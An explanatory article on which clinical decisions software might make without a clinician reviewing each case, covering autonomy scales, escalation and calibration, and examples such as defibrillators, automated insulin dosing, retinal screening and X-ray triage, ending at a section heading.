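# Which medical decisions could AI make without a clinician's review?

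## What does it mean to let software make a medical decision?

An autonomous medical decision is one that software makes about a patient's care and that takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. Most medical AI instead gives decision support. It shows a clinician a risk score, a warning or a recommended drug, and the clinician decides. The difference now matters in practice because AI can read medical records, question patients and fill in a prescription, and primary care clinicians are scarce.

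High blood pressure is an example of a condition where software might fill a gap in care. Nearly half of American adults, around 120 million people, have it. Effective drugs are cheap, yet only about one patient in four has it under control. These figures come from a February 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that assesses health technology. Participants in the workshop behind the report wanted to compare autonomous software with the care patients get now, which for many is poor or nonexistent. People who build and use these systems are often warier. One participant in the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) said "we don't like autonomy here", and the study found that healthcare "agents" mostly amount to assistance within tight limits.

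### One decision, step by step

*Optimizing hypertension treatment* (Al-Dalakta, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) describes a 58-year-old woman whose blood pressure at home is 147/95. She has type 2 diabetes and normal kidney function, and she already takes a diabetes drug and a statin. She has occasional headaches and some lightheadedness, and is reluctant to start another medicine because of side effects. The decision is whether she should start one.

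A decision about high blood pressure starts with gathering the facts. One high reading is not enough for a diagnosis, since some people's pressure rises only in the clinic, so the 2025 US guideline recommends confirming it with home or all-day monitoring (Brown, Clark and Jones, 2026, *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline*). The guideline also relies on a risk calculator called PREVENT, whose inputs include kidney function, statin use and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. Software can collect most of this from the record and a home cuff, but some devices may not measure blood pressure precisely enough. PHTI counts the July 2025 clearance of the first cuffless blood pressure monitor as a sign that the market is ready for more autonomy. The guideline, published a month later, advises against relying on cuffless devices until they become more precise. A system that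 used one would be basing its decisions on readings that might be wrong, even if it followed the guideline's other recommendations.

The recommendation itself comes almost entirely from fixed rules. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the guideline, every adult whose blood pressure averages 140/90 or more should start a drug. So should adults at 130/80 or more who have cardiovascular disease, a previous stroke, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%. Others at 130/80 or more first try three to six months of diet, exercise and similar changes. The woman qualifies for a drug on two counts. At her blood pressure, the guideline prefers two drugs of different classes in a single pill, and Al-Dalakta and colleagues choose benazepril with amlodipine. Software would also have to check for contraindications,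 facts that make a treatment unsafe for a particular patient. For example, pregnant women must not take benazepril or other drugs in its class. The thresholds don't settle how to respond to the woman's reluctance, which the doctor in the published case discusses with her.

The next step is the order. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes AI agents that prepare orders and queue them for a clinician's signature. Removing the signature would be a small technical change, because the same software could send the order straight to the pharmacy.

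When software prescribes a pill, a pharmacist still dispenses it and the patient still swallows it. With some other treatments, software can also deliver the drug. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, highlights a trial in which a learning algorithm doses the anesthetic ciprofol during surgery, with no anesthesiologist involved in the individual dosing decisions.

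Software may be most useful in follow-up. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*, a pocket edition of the guideline, calls for monthly checks after a patient starts or steps up treatment, until blood pressure is under control. But patients often go months without an adjustment, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *BP control is a team effort*. Software can prompt patients for readings every week without falling behind. Letting it change the dose is a separate decision from letting it start the drug, and a product might reasonably do one and leave the other to a doctor.

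### Who looks at the case, and when

In prior review, a clinician approves each case before anything happens to the patient. In retrospective review, the decision takes effect first, and a clinician later checks every case or a sample. In a third arrangement, no one reviews individual cases, though people may still monitor totals, such as the number of patients admitted to hospital with side effects.

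In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) define a diagnostic system as autonomous if there is no mandatory human review between its output and the clinical action. Because the review must be mandatory, a system still counts as autonomous in a clinic where a doctor could look at the output but usually has no time to.

PHTI's report sets out a scale for prescribing, with blood pressure as its example.

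| PHTI level | What the software does | When a clinician sees the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | Throughout; the clinician decides |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a dose change or flags an abnormal reading | Before any change |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm | Only when a safety threshold is crossed |
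| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Never |

PHTI places most products on the market at levels 1 and 2, finds level 3 limited in practice and calls level 4 hypothetical.

The scale is useful, but its labels can mislead. At level 3, labeled "supervised", every dose change inside the safety limits reaches the patient without a clinician having seen it. Each of those changes is an autonomous decision, so the big step comes between levels 2 and 3. Level 4 combines the power to start a drug with the absence of oversight, though software could have the first without the second. The table leaves out retrospective review, so it has no level for software that starts drugs under a narrow protocol while a doctor audits a weekly sample. It also has no level for software that only renews existing prescriptions. PHTI calls level 4 hypothetical because the US Food and Drug Administration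 (FDA) has cleared no product that works without oversight, but the same report describes a pilot in Utah, run under state permission, in which AI renews prescriptions with no human involved. Saag notes in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that the software acts alone only after a clinician has checked the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

The boundary of Level 2 is also unclear, because prior review covers both a doctor who thinks through each recommendation and one who quickly approves forty in a row. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* cites busy workflows and long sessions as reasons critical attention is hard to sustain.

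Other scales divide the range differently. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, call a system "fully autonomous" if it runs a whole workflow and hands only exceptions to a human, which is closer to PHTI's level 3. A claim that a product is autonomous therefore means little unless we know which scale the seller is using. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, avoids this problem by describing what the machine can do separately from who approves, overrides and stays accountable.

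### Rules, classifiers and language models

How people can check a machine's decisions depends on the kind of machine. A rule engine applies explicit criteria that people wrote, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The blood pressure rule above would fit in a few lines of code, but the programmer would have to decide whether "130/80 or more" means both numbers or either one, a choice human readers often don't notice. (Under the guideline's definition of stage 1 hypertension, either is enough.) A tester can then try readings on each side of every threshold and confirm that each branch works. The rule can still fail if the inputs are wrong or if its writers did not foresee a patient like the one being treated. For example, a rule that uses only blood pressures and diagnoses will miss the woman's lightheadedness.

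A trained image classifier has no such criteria for a person to read. Developers show it thousands of labelled images, and it learns patterns that separate them. Brown and Yamoah discuss CAD4TB, software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In an early validation in Tanzania, it had an area under the curve of 0.84, which means it would score a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis higher than one without it 84% of the time. Checking a classifier means measuring its errors on images whose correct answer is known, then choosing the score at which it should raise an alarm. Its performance often drops on images from other sources. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which fewer than 6% of externally validated radiology models kept their original performance.

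Language models, which learn from text and can converse, handle material that a rule engine can't, such as a rambling account of dizziness or a discharge letter that mentions an old drug reaction in its last line. Their answers can also vary between runs on the same record, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A tester has to repeat and reword each case, then run all the tests again when the developer updates the model. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds that these models tend to be overconfident, so the probability a model assigns to an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

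Designers can combine the two by having a language model collect the facts and a rule engine apply the criteria. People can then inspect the criteria, but this doesn't correct any facts the language model got wrong. Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn that a single misread laboratory value can go unnoticed in such a system and lead to a harmful recommendation.

### Escalation

Few proposals would let software decide every case. In escalation, the software passes a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. The trigger can be a fixed limit. For the blood pressure rule, sensible triggers might include a reading above 180/120, a missing kidney test or a patient who says she is unsure. A programmer can write all of these alongside the rule.

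With classifiers and language models, the trigger for escalation is often the system's own confidence, so reliable escalation depends on calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, and 67.4% would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation. The prescribers also compared systems with calibrated and uncalibrated escalation to one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so they apparently thought uncalibrated escalation was less safe than none. The survey measured opinions, mostly from a single university-associated hospital system, and did not measure patient outcomes.

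LaRocco and colleagues separate two sources of doubt in considering what the clinician should see when a case arrives. When the evidence leaves two treatments about equally good, 71% of respondents wanted the options shown side by side. If the system has instead seen too few patients like this one, the largest group, 46.9%, wanted the clinical data with no recommendation, although 36.9% still wanted the options. The reason to withhold a recommendation is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

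A very cautious threshold for escalating cases to clinicians gives them back most of the work, and *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) tells developers to ask whether their system is flooding human reviewers with noise. A looser threshold lets more errors through, and no confidence threshold catches the errors a system makes with high confidence.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that software with all these safeguards resembles closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent. That seems too strong. If the software refers 30 of every 100 patients to a clinician and prescribes for the other 70, no clinician has reviewed the decision to give those 70 a drug.

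### Medicine already delegates

Doctors have long let treatment go ahead without considering each patient themselves. Under a standing order, a clinician signs a written protocol once, and nurses or pharmacists may then treat everyone who meets its criteria. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Increasing Appropriate Vaccination* describes staff who assess and vaccinate patients with no examination or direct order from the attending provider at the time. Without a standing order, laws on medical practice would bar these vaccinations, according to Temple University's *Standing Orders for Vaccination* (2019). The blood pressure guideline also favours teams of nurses, pharmacists and others working from standardized treatment protocols. People can take nonprescription drugs without involving a clinician. A person with a headache buys ibuprofen, reads the label and works out alone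 whether the warnings apply.

Nurses already treat patients under standing orders without a doctor reviewing each case. Handing the protocol to software is new, and the open question is which decisions it may take over and on what terms. A nurse can stop if the patient looks grey and short of breath, but software has only its inputs. One suggestion from PHTI's workshop was to treat AI like a doctor in training, who earns independence by showing competence. But Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that success on one clinical task is minimal evidence about another. If they are right, a good record in adjusting doses would not entitle a system to start drugs, whereas a supervisor might fairly draw some conclusion about a young doctor's general judgement from such a record.

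A clinician can be responsible for a case without reviewing it. The physician who signs a standing order answers for the protocol without meeting the patients. A named clinician could do the same for software by approving its criteria, following its results and switching it off when they go wrong, but nothing guarantees that anyone will. Brown and Yamoah observe that accountability usually follows whoever made the decision, and that it becomes unclear when no human did. Tuberculosis patients in Tanzania whose X-rays go through software have no formal way to ask for a clinician to check the result. Someone who had little control can also be held responsible. It is unsettled who should be legally responsible, but the prescribers who answered LaRocco and colleagues' open question worried most that they would be blamed by default for an AI's mistake.

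## Which medical decisions do machines already make without a clinician checking each one?

Machines have made a few medical decisions alone for decades. Surgeons implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980, and it delivered shocks without a doctor approving each one. Software now sets insulin doses and screens for diabetic eye disease, and in some places it reads X-rays that no radiologist will look at. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* counts 184 registered trials of AI that can change a treatment without a human reviewing each change, and most of them (68%) are about controlling blood glucose.

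### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind kept on the walls of airports and gyms, decides whether a shock could help someone who has collapsed and doesn't respond. A bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and the device records the heart's electrical activity. A shock could help if the heart is in ventricular fibrillation, quivering without pumping blood, or in certain very fast rhythms. It won't restart a heart with no electrical activity. If the device decides a shock could help, most models tell the bystander to press a button, and fully automatic ones give a warning and deliver the shock themselves. A bystander can decline to press the button but can't force a shock that the device has ruled out.

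An automated external defibrillator (AED) uses a single kind of input, so developers can test it on large libraries of recorded heart rhythms labelled by experts. Under targets set by an American Heart Association task force in 1997, an AED should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation. It should withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that don't call for one. The targets are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones. The bystander also helps prevent needless shocks by using the device only on someone who is unresponsive.

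In the main randomized trial, published in 2004, Hallstrom and colleagues assigned 993 places in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, to have volunteers trained in CPR alone or in both CPR and AED use. In places with AEDs, 30 of the 128 people who had a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 in the other places. The AEDs gave no inappropriate shocks. The alternative to using an AED was waiting for an ambulance. Nobody compared the AED with a cardiologist reading the same rhythm, because a cardiologist is almost never there in time.

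An implanted defibrillator also decides when to treat the heart, without a bystander's help. A cardiologist programs the heart rate that triggers treatment and how long the device waits before acting. In a 2012 trial with 1,500 patients, Moss and colleagues compared conventional settings, which started treatment at 170 beats a minute, with settings that started it at 200. The higher threshold cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55% over an average of 1.4 years. A doctor could not have reviewed each shock in advance, but researchers improved patients' outcomes by studying many of the devices' decisions together and changing the rule behind them.

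### Insulin pumps that set the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar out of the blood. With too little insulin, blood sugar rises and over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Patients who inject insulin work out their own doses several times a day, and a clinician revises the plan at appointments. Automated dosing therefore takes over a calculation that patients mostly did themselves.

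An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that measures glucose under the skin, software that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it. MiniMed (2026) says the software in its pump, which the FDA cleared in November 2026, adjusts delivery and can add a correction dose every five minutes. That allows up to 288 adjustments a day for each patient.

Most systems need a clinician or patient to enter settings first and adjust them later. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, which the FDA cleared in May 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and older, needs only the user's body weight to start. At meals the user enters whether the amount of carbohydrate is small, medium or large. The software calculates every dose from the meal entries and sensor readings, and adapts to how the user's glucose responds.

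Randomized trials support these systems, with larger effects on high glucose than on low glucose. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of one widely used system in type 1 diabetes. Its users spent 11.75 percentage points more of the day, or nearly three extra hours, in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL than patients on standard treatment. The system did not significantly reduce daytime low glucose.

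In type 2 diabetes, the more common form, the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it, and some patients eventually need injections. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) compared automated delivery with patients' existing methods in 319 adults over 13 weeks. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and by 0.3 without it. Everyone received a glucose sensor, so the sensor alone cannot explain the difference. One patient in the automated group had a severe episode of low glucose and recovered after eating or drinking carbohydrate (HCPLive, 2025).

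The first such clearance for type 2 diabetes was based on weaker evidence. The FDA reviewed a study in which 289 adults used Insulet's SmartAdjust software for 13 weeks and compared their glucose control with what it had been before. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention participants received. Later trials make that less of a worry. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, patients on automated systems spent about five fewer hours a day with high glucose, and their time with low glucose barely changed.

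Some of the worst events in these studies happened when the software was off or the equipment failed. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis who used a fully automated system, which doesn't need the user to enter meals. They spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 37.7% with conventional treatment. One patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. The conference abstracts in *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* include a study of 90 people who switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. One child developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by lack of insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. However, an adult in the same study had two severe episodes of low blood sugar before the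 switch and two more after it.

### Insulin doses by app

Most people who take insulin inject it, so they have no pump to correct their dose during the day. They follow a prescribed dose that someone has to adjust until their glucose is under control. This process, called titration, typically happens at clinic visits three to six months apart, but software can do it every few days.

One early product was d-Nav, a handheld device that measures glucose and calculates the next insulin dose. Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management in patients*, tested it in 181 people with type 2 diabetes at three US centres. Every patient had seven contacts with health professionals over six months, and about half the patients also used d-Nav. HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage point with the device and by 0.3 without it. Both groups averaged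 0.29 episodes of low glucose a month. The trial shows that adding d-Nav to professional support improved glucose control, but it didn't test the device with much less support.

#### The voice trial

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which software on an Amazon smart speaker adjusted patients' insulin doses by voice. The researchers recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes from four Stanford primary care clinics who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. Sixteen used the software. A clinician first chose each patient's starting dose, target range for fasting glucose and rules for changing the dose. Every day the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker their latest glucose reading and how much insulin they had taken, and the speaker told them their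 next dose. The other sixteen patients' usual clinicians adjusted their insulin, and their speakers only reminded them to fill in a log.

| Result over eight weeks | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with glucose under control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
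| Doses taken as instructed, from patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

Neither group had a severe low. The software responded to all 11 mild lows in its group by cutting the dose, with no clinician involved.

More frequent dose changes probably explain most of the gap, since the voice group's insulin changed more than four times as often. A nurse who phoned every week with the same rules might have done as well, but few clinics have a nurse free to do this, so the software could still be useful. The study is also small, and the difference of 56 percentage points in the share of patients under control had a confidence interval from 21 to 91. Sixteen people followed for eight weeks are far too few to show how often a rare, severe episode of low blood sugar would happen.

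Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the technology to let AI decide the titration independently, because it follows a physician-approved protocol, but they also describe the dose changes as autonomous. Both descriptions are fair, because the physician decides how the dose should respond to glucose and the software then sets each patient's dose, such as 24 units tonight instead of 22, without anyone reviewing the case.

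#### What the FDA cleared

The founders of UpDoc, a California company, led the Stanford trial. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the company's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared its product on 23 December. Some reports date the clearance to 2026, probably because UpDoc (2026) announced its clearance only on 25 June that year. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, cautioned the same day in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance that was not yet public.

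The December clearance covers adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription for the app. As the FDA (2025) describes it, a trained clinician enters a plan for each patient: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their glucose, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took, by typing or talking. The software then gives them their next dose within these limits:

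- Each change is at most 20% up or down, unless the clinician chooses another limit.
- The dose can go up every three to ten days, depending on the insulin and the clinician's choice.
- The dose can go down daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- A symptom that the plan covers can change the dose, or lock the app and send the patient to get medical help.
- A symptom that the plan doesn't cover always locks the app.

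The cap on each change gives limited protection, because a dose that rises by 20% every three days doubles in twelve days. Over several weeks, the effective limit is the maximum dose the clinician entered at the start, so a careless entry there could matter more than any single calculation. The rule about unfamiliar symptoms gives better protection because it triggers escalation without relying on the software's estimate of its own confidence.

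UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance. The company supplied tests of its software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use the app correctly, and the FDA accepted that the app was substantially equivalent to d-Nav. But d-Nav raises doses no more than once a week, while UpDoc can raise them every three days and also converses with patients. The Stanford trial is helpful background, but its patients used an earlier system on a smart speaker.

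UpDoc says its product is the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients talk with a language model. The FDA's public documents don't mention a language model, but they do require a rule engine for the dose. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the same inputs must keep producing the same insulin instruction even after the company updates the product. Innolitics infers that a language model gathers the facts and fixed rules calculate the dose. With that design, if a patient says "eighty" and the app records 180, the rules could work as intended and still raise the dose of someone who needs less insulin. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such errors.

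The FDA also approved in advance some changes that UpDoc may make without a new application. The company can add support for more languages and insulins, raise the maximum dose that clinicians can enter, and redefine which symptoms count as signs of low glucose. It has to test each change against criteria set beforehand. Small changes to definitions like these can still alter what happens to a patient, even if the dosing formula stays the same.

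UpDoc names Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health as early users, and ARPA-H, a US government research agency, chose the company in September 2026 to build a heart-failure agent (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*).

#### Without a clinician's settings

DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026) announced in September that adults with type 2 diabetes can get insulin doses from its app, MODI, without a clinician entering the initial settings or approving any change. The older UpDoc needs a clinician to enter those settings, which is the step that makes it look most like a standing order. MODI uses a continuous glucose sensor, so it doesn't depend on readings that patients type in or say aloud. The company bases its safety claims partly on a study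 in Slovenia that it publicised in March.

With all of these apps, patients still inject themselves and can ignore the advice. In one trial of a calculator that adapted mealtime doses to each person with type 1 diabetes, patients accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, which reviews the trial, reports no improvement in glucose control. The patients' caution may have reduced the benefit or protected them from bad doses, but the overall result doesn't show which.

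### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness and often has no symptoms until late. Treatment works best early, so patients need regular eye exams, but many don't get them.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy in primary care with no eye specialist reading the images. A staff member photographs both eyes with a special camera, and the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist for more than mild retinopathy or recommends another screening in a year. It doesn't prescribe treatment or look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma.

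Abràmoff and colleagues ran the pivotal trial at ten primary care sites, with 900 adults who had diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and got four hours of training. The researchers compared the software's results with specialists' grades of more detailed images, made at an independent reading centre. The software detected 87.2% of patients who had more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). It gave a result for 96.1% of patients whose reference images could be graded.

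So about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease would get a reassuring result and be told to come back in a year, though some of them would otherwise have had no exam at all. In a randomized trial published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either an AI exam during a diabetes clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. If only 22% of patients see a specialist, even a perfect specialist will find at most about 22% of the cases, assuming that patients who go are no more likely to have the disease than those who don't.

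Finding the disease helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, 64% of those with an abnormal AI result did so. In Mathenge and colleagues' 2022 study in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who got their AI result immediately went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited several days for a human grader's result.

Doctors were slow to adopt AI retinal screening. Wu and colleagues searched a large database of US insurance claims up to June 2023 and found only about 15,000 for this screening, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. The database doesn't cover every patient, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Even without a specialist's review, a clinic has to buy a camera, find a room for it and have someone take the photographs.

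### X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions

Letting software read an image without a human is easiest to defend when another test follows. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. Someone with a suspicious X-ray then gives a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium. The software used in Tanzania, described earlier, works this way. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without software, X-rays there may not be read at all.

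Clearing an X-ray as normal is different, because it usually ends the investigation. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for this in 2022. When it rates a chest X-ray as very likely to be normal, it issues a final report, and it sends every other image to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested such a tool on 1,529 X-rays from four Danish hospitals, without using its reports in patients' care. It correctly flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images for a radiologist. Missing so few meant that it could clear only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. Radiologists would be spared about one chest X-ray in thirteen, mostly those that are quickest to read.

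Most trials of AI for reading mammograms keep at least one human reader. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software sorted the images by risk and sent low-risk ones to a single radiologist, which reduced the reading workload by 44%. A Stockholm study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the software alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and radiologists then discussed any image that at least one reader had flagged. AI alone would have led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together. If AI were the only reader, radiologists would still decide which flagged women to call back, but nobody would check the mammograms it didn't flag. In the study itself, radiologists read every mammogram, so no woman was cleared by AI alone.

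England has gone further with skin lesions. DERM, made by the company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of lesions from patients referred for an urgent skin cancer check. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, allowed its use for three years while the service collects more evidence. Most urgent referrals turn out not to be cancer, so if software can safely remove the harmless cases from the queue, dermatologists can see the others sooner. But if it wrongly rules out a melanoma, the cancer could spread before anyone looks again.

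### How an error would come to light

All of these machines work from something a sensor or camera can measure, and they choose from a short list of actions. They differ in what happens after a mistake.

| Decision | A harmful error | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| AED: shock or not | No shock when one was needed | The device's next check, or the ambulance crew, within minutes |
| Pump: insulin dose | Too much insulin | The glucose sensor, usually within an hour or so |
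| App: insulin dose | A dose that is too high | Symptoms or the next glucose reading, within hours or days |
| Eye screening: refer or not | Missed retinopathy | The next screening, about a year later |
| X-ray: normal or not | A missed tumour | Symptoms or another X-ray, possibly much later |

The insulin systems can use the next glucose reading to correct their own errors. If tonight's dose is slightly too high, tomorrow's reading will be low and the software will reduce the dose. A screening system can't correct itself this way and relies on people to catch its errors. A specialist will examine every patient the eye-screening software refers, so a false alarm means an unnecessary trip. Patients it wrongly clears don't see a specialist, and their safety depends on coming back the following year.

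Recommending a vaccine or a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is a yes-or-no decision like eye screening, but a yes leads to treatment rather than an examination. If software wrongly recommends a statin, there may be no later appointment where someone checks the recommendation. Muscle pain or a blood test might reveal some errors. The benefit is harder to see, because a patient who goes ten years without a heart attack might not have had one without the drug either. A daily glucose reading can show that an insulin dose was wrong for a particular person, but the evidence for a statin comes mostly from comparing large groups. A vaccine can't be adjusted once the patient has had it, so the check for contraindications has to be right the first time.

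With most of these machines, a clinician first decides whether the patient needs the treatment. Before a pump or UpDoc calculates its first dose, a clinician has concluded that the patient has diabetes and needs insulin, and the software decides only how much to give. Delegating the decision about a statin or a vaccine would mean letting software decide whether the patient should have the treatment at all.

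## What makes a decision suitable for delegation?

Deciding whether to treat a patient means weighing the chance that the treatment will help against the chance that it will do harm. In 1975 two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this into a formula. The formula is useful for thinking about delegation because it separates facts that software could look up from judgements that a person has to make.

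### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability P that a patient has some condition. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment then brings an average gain of P × B and an average loss of (1 − P) × H, so it is worth giving when

P × B > (1 − P) × H.

Collecting the P terms on one side gives P × (H + B) > H, and therefore

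P > H / (H + B).

A doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10% if the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, and above 50% if the two are equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

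Pauker and Kassirer later covered cases where a test is available, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats if it is above an upper one, and orders the test if it is in between. Software could use two thresholds in the same way, but refer the cases in between to a clinician instead of ordering a test. The range of cases worth referring is wider when the clinician's judgement is better and the wait is shorter.

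Preventive drugs need a different version of the threshold formula, because the decision depends on how likely a future event is, and there may be no hidden disease to find. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) works through the case of rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots, for people who have already had one. In the trial it uses, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when it lowers the patient's risk of another clot by more than 4.8 percentage points. With an 81% reduction, that means the risk without treatment must be above 5.9%. Putting the same figures into the diagnostic formula counts the risk of another clot twice and gives a threshold of 83%, which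 no guideline recommends. A program that used the diagnostic formula for preventive drugs would repeat this mistake for every patient.

A guideline that recommends treatment above a certain risk already reflects a judgement that the benefit outweighs the harm, so software only has to estimate the patient's risk. People still make that judgement, and they revise it. In 2014, for example, NICE lowered its threshold for offering statins from a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 20% to 10%.

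A decision suits delegation best if errors are mild or reversible, the criteria are written down, and the software has all the facts and some way to check them. The right answer should depend little on the patient's preferences. Mistakes should become apparent soon, and the software should be able to reach a human when necessary.

### Errors that are mild or reversible

Raising a blood pressure drug by one step is suitable for delegation because a patient who gets dizzy can go back to the old dose. Chemotherapy can't be taken back out of the patient, so its dosing is unsuitable. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe a patient with declining kidney function for whom an AI drafts a plausible dose that may not reflect recent adjustments or the trend in the blood tests. They would never let AI carry out chemotherapy dosing, and they also reserve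 final diagnosis and "treatment selection" for doctors. "Treatment selection" seems too broad, since it includes both skin cream and chemotherapy. Their own sorting questions, about how severe and reversible an error would be and how easily someone could verify the output, would separate the two.

The same task can also be safe for one patient and risky for another. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* points out that booking a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but not if the patient has recently had low blood pressure or worsening kidney tests. It would keep a clinician involved whenever a heart failure patient starts a drug or changes a dose. By contrast, in MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* (2026), two informatics leaders at the hospital system NYU Langone expect software to adjust drugs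 for ordinary high blood pressure on its own within about five years. These positions could both be right, because heart failure patients are sicker and an error is more likely to harm them.

Whether a decision is suitable for delegation also depends on the setting. One person interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a later visit can correct mistakes, but not in an emergency room.

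Starting with low-risk patients is safer, but they also have the least to gain from delegation. Participants in the workshop behind PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) disagreed about which patients should come first, and some preferred to begin wherever current care is worst, however complex the patients. That makes sense if the alternative is no treatment, but it also means using new software on the patients it could hurt most.

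### Criteria in writing

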